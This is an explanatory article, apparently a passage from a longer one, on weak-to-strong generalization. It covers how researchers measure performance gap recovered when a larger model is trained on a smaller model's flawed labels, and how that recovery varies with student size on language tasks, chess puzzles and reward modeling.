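# Weak-to-strong generalization and student size: when larger models outgrow their supervisors' errors

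## How the experiment works and how recovery is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model learns a task from a smaller model's flawed answers and ends up doing the task better than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and ran the first large set of experiments on it at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. Researchers are interested in the effect because they want to know how people might train AI systems more capable than themselves.

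Developers steer AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run, so the ratings would contain mistakes. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), called people in that position "weak supervisors."

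In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. This setup needs no human labelers and works with any pair of models and any task that has known answers. Researchers can use those answers to check how good the large model has become, which people supervising a superhuman system could not do. The analogy is imperfect because a small model's mistakes may differ in kind from a person's.

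### Three models and one test

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Finetuning is a much shorter second stage that adjusts the pretrained model to a particular task using labeled examples. A weak-to-strong experiment takes place entirely during finetuning.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice item, for instance, became several question-and-answer pairs, each of which a model had to mark as correct or incorrect. They balanced the test sets so that guessing would score 50%. They then split each dataset into two halves and kept items that shared a question or premise in the same one.

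The procedure has three steps.

1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers finetune a small pretrained model on the first half of the data, using the dataset's own answers (the ground truth). This model then predicts answers for the second half. Its predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
2. **Strong student.** They finetune a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true answers.
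3. **Strong ceiling.** They finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on ground truth, to find out how well it can do the task under ordinary training.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers score against ground truth.

The split matters because a model tends to do better on examples it has already trained on. If the supervisor had labeled its own training half, its labels would have contained fewer errors than it makes on new examples. The student never trains on true answers. On the language tasks, the researchers even used weak labels to decide when to stop training, by tracking how well the student matched them on a separate validation set. The researchers could see the ground truth while developing methods, so they risked tuning a method to the test. To reduce that risk, they kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks out of development.

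A weak label on these tasks is a probability. The supervisor might put 80% on "yes" and 20% on "no," and the student trains on those numbers, called soft labels, instead of on a flat "yes." Training aims to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label's. It grows steeply when the student is confident in an answer with a low probability in the label. Naive finetuning means training the student on weak labels with cross-entropy alone.

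The team adapted the method slightly for its two other kinds of task. In chess, the weak label is the single move the supervisor rates most likely. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. In reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two responses people prefer, the label is again a probability. Later researchers have mostly kept the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, describes the same three steps and the same score.

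### What "size" means

In the 2023 study, student size means pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation used to pretrain a model. The models were base models, with no further training as chat assistants. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their compute varied by a factor of about ten million. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the study, plots each model's size as a fraction of GPT-4's compute, with supervisors ranging from roughly one ten-millionth to one tenth. Because the models' architecture and data are much the same, a difference between two students mostly reflects scale.

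The study's best-known results involve a "GPT-2-level" supervisor. This supervisor was a small member of the GPT-4 family, and "GPT-2-level" refers to a level of compute. The series did not include the models known as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Most later work instead measures model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that studies open models, paired a Qwen1.5 supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters with a Llama 3 student of 8 billion. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, both from the Qwen series.

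To compare such pairs with the original series, EleutherAI used a rough conversion between parameters and compute. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so if developers increase both in step, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. EleutherAI's student has 16 times its supervisor's parameters, which implies about 256 times the compute. By the same rule, a ten-million-fold range of compute corresponds to about a 3,000-fold range of parameters. Both open-model pairs therefore have a far smaller supervisor-student gap than the widest in the 2023 study. The rule is crude for models from different developers, who may use very different amounts of text per parameter, and in a mixed pair the effect of size is hard to separate from differences in data and design.

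### Performance gap recovered

The student's accuracy alone is hard to interpret. A score of 75% might be a triumph or a disappointment, depending on how good the labels were and what the student could have done with better ones. Burns and colleagues therefore reported a ratio, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling, which is what the student would have scored if trained on true answers, is 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

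A larger student with a ceiling of 95% might also score 75% after training on the same weak labels. It would answer as many questions correctly as the smaller student, but its PGR would be 15/35, or 0.43. It would need to score 77.5% to match the smaller student's PGR of 0.5. At 76%, it would be more accurate than the smaller student but still have a lower PGR.

| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
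|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 75% | 95% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 76% | 95% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 61% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 62% | 62% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 58% | 90% | −0.07 |

*Invented scores, to show how the ratio behaves.*

Larger models usually have higher ceilings, so a PGR that falls as students grow may mean that the students are getting worse, are no better or worse, or are improving more slowly than their ceilings. Only the accuracy curves can distinguish these cases. This matters for the chess puzzles, where PGR fell with student size.

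The ratio also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. In the fourth and fifth rows of the table, one extra point of accuracy raises PGR from 0.5 to 1. With a ceiling of 90%, the same point raises it by about 0.03. Test scores have sampling error, and a small denominator magnifies it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of ratio in a related experiment and describes the values as noisy and heavy-tailed, with no limit on their magnitude when floor and ceiling are similar.

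Researchers have handled this in several ways. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which left almost no gap to recover. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. When a study covers many tasks, the result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after PGR is calculated. For example, if the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60, 75 and 90 on one task and 88, 90 and 89 on another, the PGRs are 0.5 and 2. Their mean is 1.25, which would suggest that students beat their ceilings by a wide margin. Averaging the accuracies first gives a PGR of 0.55. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* averages first for this reason, while Burns and colleagues reported the median across their language tasks,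 which also limits the effect of an extreme value. PGR figures from two papers can therefore be slightly different quantities.

PGR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an image-recognition experiment in which the supervisor had to label pictures unlike those it had trained on. The student scored below the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

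### Imitation or the intended concept

A student trained on weak labels could learn to imitate its supervisor by predicting the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Complete imitation gives a PGR of 0. The student could instead learn the intended concept, which the labels reflect imperfectly, such as "mark the answer correct if it is true." Its PGR would then approach 1. Most students have a PGR between 0 and 1.

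On its face, the training favors imitation. If a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 60% right, a student that always gave the true answer would match 600 of the labels, while a student that copied the supervisor would match all 1,000. Cross-entropy penalizes the mismatch. If the supervisor puts 80% on a wrong answer, a student that also puts 80% on it incurs a loss of about 0.50, the lowest available for that label, while a student that is 95% sure of the true answer incurs about 2.41. Training therefore pushes the student back toward the supervisor's answer whenever it correctly disagrees. Burns and colleagues accepted that, with unlimited data, naive finetuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

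A PGR of 0 can come from a student that has learned its supervisor's habits well enough to reproduce them on new questions. This differs from memorizing training examples because, as EleutherAI pointed out, the student has not seen the test items before. Recovery therefore depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting its supervisor's labels, even though it is trained to do so.

Pretraining can help the student avoid copying its supervisor's errors. A large model that has read a great deal of text may already represent whether a review is favorable or whether a scientific claim is true. It then needs the labels only to identify which of the concepts it already represents it should report, and labels that are right more often than wrong may be enough for that. The student may have no such representation of the supervisor's particular mistakes, so it would have to learn them from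 limited finetuning data. On the language tasks, the students made at most two passes through that data. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when a pretrained model's internal representations yield it readily.

EleutherAI described the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth. More finetuning data should therefore favor imitation of the supervisor. The argument alone leaves it less clear whether a bigger student should favor recovery, because the concept may be more salient in a larger model, but that model also has more capacity to fit the supervisor's errors.

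Researchers cannot tell from PGR alone whether a student has copied its supervisor's errors or made its own. If both models score 60%, PGR is 0 even if they got different questions wrong. To find out, they have to compare the two models' answers question by question.

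## Language tasks: recovery that grew with student size

The best evidence that larger students recover more of the gap comes from the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used. Their subjects include ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). One dataset, SciQ, contains simple science questions.

The team converted this material into yes-or-no questions. A science question with four options gives three wrong answers for every right one, so a model could score 75% by always answering no. To prevent this, the team kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each question. Where one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two were even. They also replaced each model's final layer, which normally scores every possible next word, with a two-output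 layer that started from the model's existing weights for "0" and "1."

The team tuned the training settings on models smaller than GPT-4 and on only eight of the datasets, so the trend with size is less likely to result from how they chose those settings.

### Results by size

With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors at almost every combination of sizes. Median PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. It rose with both supervisor and student size, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

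People usually quote the result that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. But for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR was only about 0.25.

A PGR that rises with student size is easier to interpret than one that falls, because it normally means accuracy has risen too. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. A student with a ceiling of 80% and a PGR of 0.3 scores 66%, while a larger one with a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5 scores 75%. The larger student scores 9 points higher with a ceiling only 10 points higher, whereas the smaller student gained just 6 of the 20 points between the supervisor and its ceiling.

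The supervisor-student gap does not determine recovery by itself. Recovery rose when the gap was widened by using a larger student with the same supervisor, but fell when it was widened by using a smaller supervisor with the same student. On these tasks, then, a weak supervisor's poor labels hurt recovery, and a large student could partly make up for them.

### Variation between datasets

These PGR figures are medians, so recovery was at or below the stated value on half of the datasets. Burns and colleagues plotted all 22 datasets separately but, for confidentiality, replaced their names with randomly ordered numbers. Readers can see that results differ between datasets, but cannot tell which kinds of task are responsible.

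The datasets that depart furthest from the general pattern show inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as models get larger. On some of the 22 datasets, this happened even when the models trained on true answers. A larger student then has a lower ceiling, which can make PGR misleading. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 69% and the ceiling 68%, PGR is 0.5, although the student is less accurate than its supervisor and more accurate than its supposed ceiling.

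The median also hides some of this variation. The dataset in the middle of the ranking at one model size may not be in the middle at the next, so the median can rise while recovery on several datasets falls. The trend with student size therefore describes a typical dataset from this collection and would be a poor guide to recovery on a particular new task.

### Whether large models already knew the tasks

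The simplest explanation for the trend is that large models can already do these tasks, so almost any labels would bring the ability out. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the datasets by prompting the models without finetuning them. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, and five-shot prompts added five labeled examples. For SciQ, the instruction explained that a science question and an answer would follow, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 if not.

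With true labels in the examples, both kinds of prompting worked badly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest, where five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. The largest models evidently had most of the relevant knowledge before finetuning. They also had the highest recovery as students, as the simple explanation would predict.

The team then repeated the five-shot test with labels from weak supervisors. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, but it improved as the supervisor got better. Some loss is unsurprising with so few examples, since a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, will give five correct labels in only about one prompt in six. Prompting with weak labels was worse than naive finetuning on them for small students, but as good or better for the largest ones.

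Prior knowledge therefore explains a good deal, but alone it predicts more recovery than the naive students achieved. If a few correct examples can bring GPT-4 close to its finetuned accuracy, a student that relied only on prior knowledge should have a PGR near 1. The naive students' PGR was typically around 0.5, or lower with the weakest supervisors. When trained on flawed labels, the models apparently lost some of the knowledge that prompting could bring out. The comparison is rough, since the prompting results are averages over seven tasks and the recovery figures are medians over 22. It may also be too favorable to prompting, because the pretraining data probably included material resembling many of the tasks.

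### Separating pretraining from parameter count

If prior knowledge drives recovery, pretraining a student on more text should help even when its number of parameters stays the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with two open models whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. They used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models of about 1 billion parameters as supervisors.

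The students did reward modeling instead of the 22 language tasks, with one dataset of preferences about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The researchers froze the pretrained model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. (Burns and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut on some of their language tasks and got results qualitatively like those of full finetuning.)

Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent in the first 15 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. With further pretraining, accuracy improved, passed the supervisor's level, and eventually leveled off and fluctuated. Parameter count alone is not enough, since a model with 6.9 billion parameters and little pretraining could not outperform a supervisor with 1 billion. The leveling off suggests that more pretraining at a fixed size stops helping at some point.

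The researchers also measured how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from each copy's activations. On the harmlessness data, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the Pythia students did, and it predicted their success better than pretraining loss did. Some of that correlation is expected because the students were also linear layers on the same frozen activations. The result still fits the idea that recovery depends on how salient the task is in the pretrained model.

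### Later tests with open models

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) has the most informative recent figures on student size. The paper is mainly about a method for filtering weak labels, but it also reports results for students trained on randomly chosen weak labels, which amounts to naive finetuning. These students came in several sizes from two open model families, Qwen3 and OLMo2, and the paper averages their accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisors were the smallest model in each family, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6%, and OLMo2-1B, which scored 43.1%.

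Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from a different starting point, the student's own accuracy before finetuning. They calculate how much the student improves with true answers, then what share of that improvement weak labels provide. The table lists this share as "gain recovered." The PGR column applies the formula of Burns and colleagues to the same accuracies.

| Student | Before finetuning | Weak labels | True answers | Gain recovered | PGR |
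|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 0.97 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 0.83 |

Larger students were more accurate in both families, but PGR did not rise steadily with size in either. It was so close to 1 throughout in Qwen3 that it had little room to rise, and it fell slightly in OLMo2.

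PGR is so high because it counts whatever the student could do before finetuning as recovery. The column of pre-finetuning scores shows that every one of these students was already far ahead of its supervisor. Without any finetuning, the Qwen3 students would have had PGRs between 0.69 and 0.78, and OLMo2-13B would have had 0.81.

The results were less encouraging for OLMo2, where weak labels provided a smaller share of the gain from true answers as the student grew. Weak labels improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 4.2 points, compared with 8.7 for true answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the improvements were 0.9 and 7.4 points. Qwen3 showed no clear trend. With two families and a handful of sizes, it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

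The supervisors in this experiment were also weaker than they would have been in the 2023 design, because the researchers did not first finetune them on the benchmarks' true answers. This widened the students' initial lead, but the students would have led anyway. Qwen3-0.6B reaches 61.9% when finetuned on true answers, still below the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score with no finetuning.

On competition mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train students on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only about 4% of the test problems. The unfiltered answers gave a 4-billion-parameter student 72.5% of the gain available from true answers, and an 8-billion-parameter student 83.5%. This agrees with the 2023 trend, but the comparison includes only two students.

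Few other studies from 2025 and 2026 vary student size within an open model family, and those that do are narrow. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether several weak supervisors work better than one. They paired Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, mainly on QuaRTz, one of the 22 datasets. Combining supervisors helped at most sizes, except where the models were too small to learn anything meaningful, but they draw no conclusions about how a naively trained student changes as it grows.

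Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used four Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters and four GPT-2 models on a single dataset of harmlessness preferences. A given student did better with a larger supervisor, as in the 2023 study. The larger models also tended to be less well calibrated, so a larger student could be more accurate while the probabilities it gave were a worse match for how often it was right.

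*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports bigger improvements for larger students, but with a new alignment method rather than naive finetuning. In one comparison, the student grew from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, but the supervisor also grew from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, so the bigger improvement could have come from the better supervisor.

Researchers have more often kept the student's size fixed or nearly fixed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses one student, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors. In its test of general-purpose language models, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) pairs one strong model, Qwen-7B, with 28 weaker ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 15 of the original language tasks, but its three students all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. EleutherAI's replication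 used one pair of models.

The evidence for the original trend therefore still comes mostly from OpenAI's own models. Even the Qwen3 series in the table, counting its supervisor, covers only a 23-fold range of parameters, compared with roughly 3,000-fold for the 2023 models. A trend that is obvious across 3,000-fold could easily be too small to see in the Qwen3 series.

### Weak teachers during pretraining

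All of these students had finished, or at least begun, training on ordinary text before they saw a weak label. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied what happens when a smaller model helps teach a larger one from the start of training. They used a form of distillation, in which a student learns to match the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible next word.

They built models of 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters with the same general architecture, and trained each student from scratch on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text. The training penalty combined two parts:

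loss = (1 − α) × error on the true next token + α × mismatch with the teacher

At α = 0 this is ordinary pretraining, and at α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. Lu and Liu tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and reported the best for each kind of evaluation. They compared each student with a model of the same size that had no teacher. The table shows results for teachers that were smaller than the student and had also trained on 50 billion tokens.

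| Teacher | Student | In-domain text | Other text | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B | 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 0.7B | 8.0B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | 3.8B | −0.3% | +2.7% | +0.1% |
| 1.7B | 8.0B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | 8.0B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |

*Change relative to a student of the same size with no teacher. Positive numbers are improvements.*

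The first two columns of results use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so an improvement there means lower perplexity. "In-domain" text comes from the same source as the training data, and "other text" covers 11 collections, including news, code, law and mathematics. The downstream tasks are 15 benchmarks, some of which are also among the 22 datasets.

A smaller teacher always made the student slightly worse at predicting in-domain text but better at predicting other text. It also helped on downstream tasks, except that the largest student did slightly worse with the smallest teacher. Some of the downstream gains are tiny, and picking the best of six values of α tends to inflate them.

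On at least two of the measures, the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher was less useful to larger students. The in-domain loss grew with each step up in student size, and the downstream gain shrank until it became a loss. This does not contradict the 2023 trend, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Burns and colleagues compared students with their supervisors. Lu and Liu tested whether a weak teacher helps a student that is also learning from real text, and a larger model learns more from that text on its own.

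The true next tokens were essential. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the best α was almost always 0.2, the lowest nonzero value Lu and Liu tried, which left most of the weight on the true tokens. They also trained 1.7-billion-parameter students at α = 1, the closest they came to training a student only on weak labels. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, in-domain perplexity was 21.8% worse than the 12.2 of a student with no teacher, or about 14.9, which matched the teacher's own perplexity. The PGR on this measure was therefore roughly zero.

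*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments with between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of distillation data. Students larger than their teacher outperformed it only while the data was limited. With enough data, their error rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger model can represent whatever the smaller one computes, and it eventually does so when given enough examples of the teacher's output. The finetuned students in the 2023 study were in a much better position to outperform their supervisors because they had extensive pretraining and comparatively few weak labels to imitate.

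## Chess and reward modeling: recovery that shrank or stayed low

Burns and colleagues ran the same experiment on chess puzzles and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. PGR on the chess puzzles fell as students got larger, while PGR on reward modeling was low at almost every combination of supervisor and student sizes.

### Chess puzzles

The puzzles come from Lichess, a chess website. Each puzzle is a position with a known best line of play, which can run to several moves, but the models had to find only the first. They were given the moves of the game up to that point in standard notation and had to write the next one. In that notation, "Qxc1+" means that the queen captures a piece on c1 and gives check. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the dataset's move.

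The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and another 5,000 formed the test set. A chess position usually allows dozens of legal moves, so guessing is right far less often than the 50% expected on the language tasks. The models made five passes through their training data, compared with at most two on the language tasks, and the researchers did not stop training early. This gave students more chances to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

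PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose substantially with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew.

With the smallest supervisors, recovery fell mostly because models trained on true answers kept improving with size while student accuracy stayed roughly flat. More generally, the accuracy curves bent downward as students grew, and Burns and colleagues thought the largest students might be losing accuracy.

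Larger models were better at the puzzles even before finetuning and, more worryingly, some large students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model without finetuning. PGR does not reveal this loss. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, a large model solves 40% before finetuning, and its ceiling is 70%. If training on weak labels brings the large model down to 30%, its PGR is still 0.2, although its accuracy has fallen by a quarter.

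### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Since students did well across small gaps and badly across large ones, Burns and colleagues tried dividing a large gap into smaller steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, the supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student.

Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the largest learns directly from the supervisor and recovers 5% of the gap, it will solve 23%. If the supervisor instead trains the smallest model, which trains the next, which trains the largest, and each recovers 40% of the gap between its own supervisor and its ceiling, they will solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

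The researchers trained students of two intermediate sizes before the final one, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising at student sizes where it had leveled off with naive finetuning. Some of the benefit may have come from the additional puzzles, since the three steps used three times as many as direct training.

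In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. This did not surprise Burns and colleagues. PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so they saw less reason to split the gap into smaller steps.

That explanation seems incomplete. In the example above, three steps would beat one even if PGR were 40% for every gap, because direct training would then reach only 44%. The arithmetic assumes that a student trained on weak labels is as good a supervisor as an equally accurate model trained on true answers. The reward-modeling result suggests that the student may be a worse supervisor, perhaps because its labels still contain errors from the first supervisor.

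Later studies of bootstrapping on other tasks had mixed results. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that adding one intermediate model improved results when the final student was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found no benefit from bootstrapping when the first teacher had 0.5 billion parameters. In its method, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns to them.

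| Student | Direct training | Through intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The training method is too different for this to overturn the chess result, but bootstrapping clearly does not help in every setting.

It also seems to matter that each model in the chain is larger than the last. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) used a trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a second version of the same model on the new labels. The second version got fewer answers right than the first, which they attribute to overconfidence and a loss of variety in the labels.

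### A later chess experiment

There seems to be no exact replication of the 2023 chess experiment. The closest is a study of weak-label filtering by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which included Lichess puzzles. The table shows results for their students trained on 50,000 randomly chosen weak labels, with PGR calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Supervisor | Student | Weak labels | True answers | PGR |
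|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |

Accuracy rose with student size in both families, and PGR did not tend to fall as it had in 2023. The largest Qwen3 student nearly reached its ceiling with a supervisor that got 93% of the puzzles wrong.

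Several differences in design could explain this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues described the board in words, listing each piece and its square, instead of giving the game record. In that format every model scored 0% before finetuning, and many could not write a valid move. A student could therefore learn something useful, such as what a legal move looks like, even from a wrong label, and it had no measurable puzzle skill to lose. The students in the 2023 experiment had seen game records in pretraining and could already solve some of the puzzles.

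The supervisors also trained on only 10,000 true answers, whereas the ceiling models trained on 50,000, so part of the gap came from the amount of training and not from model size. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 student trained on labels from a supervisor of its own size scored 34.7%, about 6 points more than that supervisor. Finally, students made one pass through the labels instead of five, which gave them less opportunity to learn the errors in them.

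Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried bootstrapping with unfiltered labels, which raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0% to 30.1%. The two larger students gained a percentage point or less. This agrees in direction with the 2023 result, although direct training had left the largest student little room to improve.

### Why recovery fell on chess

Burns and colleagues did not settle why chess behaved differently from the language tasks. One possibility is that the best move is not a salient concept for these models. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. Such players often miss the best move, so a pretrained model might represent what a good player would do more readily than what the best move is.

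Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, for example by pretraining otherwise identical models on best moves. It may also be incomplete. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that a chess model trained on human games can outperform the players who produced them, so learning from played moves does not rule out finding better ones. The largest models in the 2023 experiment were also better at the puzzles than smaller ones before finetuning, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why some of them got worse.

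The evidence on puzzle difficulty is more direct. Lichess gives puzzles Elo ratings too, by treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on true answers to easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300, and tested them on the full range. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse.

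Since all the labels in that experiment were correct, supervisor errors could not have caused the poor results on hard puzzles. If a weak supervisor is right mainly on easy puzzles, even its correct labels may not help a large student much on hard ones. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that is easy for them may be hard for a model.

Another possibility is that chess has too many acceptable answers. The dataset accepts only one move, so a supervisor's good alternative could count as an error. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined weak labels that their filter had kept but the dataset marked as wrong. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, often rated those moves above the dataset's answers. Replacing those labels with the dataset's answers slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Some positions therefore do have more than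 one good answer, but the replacement affected fewer than 5% of labels in a specially selected set. How often such cases occur among ordinary supervisor errors is still unknown.

Having many possible moves might even help a student. If a supervisor is right on 7% of yes-or-no questions, its student could only learn the opposite of the task. In chess, the wrong labels can be spread over dozens of moves, so the right move may still be the most common label in similar positions. This could partly explain why the Qwen3 students did so well, but it is untested.

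### Reward modeling

A reward model reads a conversation and a possible response, then gives the response a score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person has chosen the better of two responses. The model scores each response separately, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference:

P(response 2 preferred) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If they are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If the second response scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

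In the weak-to-strong version, the weak labels are the supervisor's predicted probabilities. Other designs discard some of this information. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses weak reward models only to pick the winner of each pair, and the strong model trains on that choice.

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of the datasets behind ChatGPT's reward models, and students made one pass through the data. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. If the supervisor agreed with human raters on 60% of comparisons and the ceiling were 70%, a student with a PGR of 10% would reach only 61%. Unlike on the language tasks, PGR did not clearly improve with larger students.

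This is the most discouraging of the 2023 results because reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted preferences. The team did not train an assistant with them, so it is unknown how the students' errors would have affected its behavior.

### Noisy preferences and low salience

Human preferences are noisy, since two people may reasonably choose different responses. This is a tempting explanation for the low PGR, but random noise in the test answers cannot produce it. If a fraction ε of the test answers is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of:

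measured accuracy = a(1 − 2ε) + ε

The difference between any two models therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which cancels out of PGR. With 10% of answers flipped, scores of 60%, 75% and 90% become 58%, 70% and 82%, and PGR is still 0.5. But the PGR estimate becomes less precise because the gap is smaller. Random noise in the training data also lowers the ceiling, which would tend to raise PGR.

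Raters may also disagree systematically, for example by favoring long answers or a particular tone, and a supervisor could learn these habits and pass them on to its student. Burns and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed to the low recovery, and they listed the difference between reward modeling and the language tasks as an open question.

The researchers tested whether the task was insufficiently salient to the student. Before training on weak labels, they used what they call generative finetuning, training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses without indicating which responses people preferred. The idea was that a model more familiar with this kind of text might represent the quality of a response more readily. The text included the responses that raters had ranked worst, so the procedure should not have revealed the preferences.

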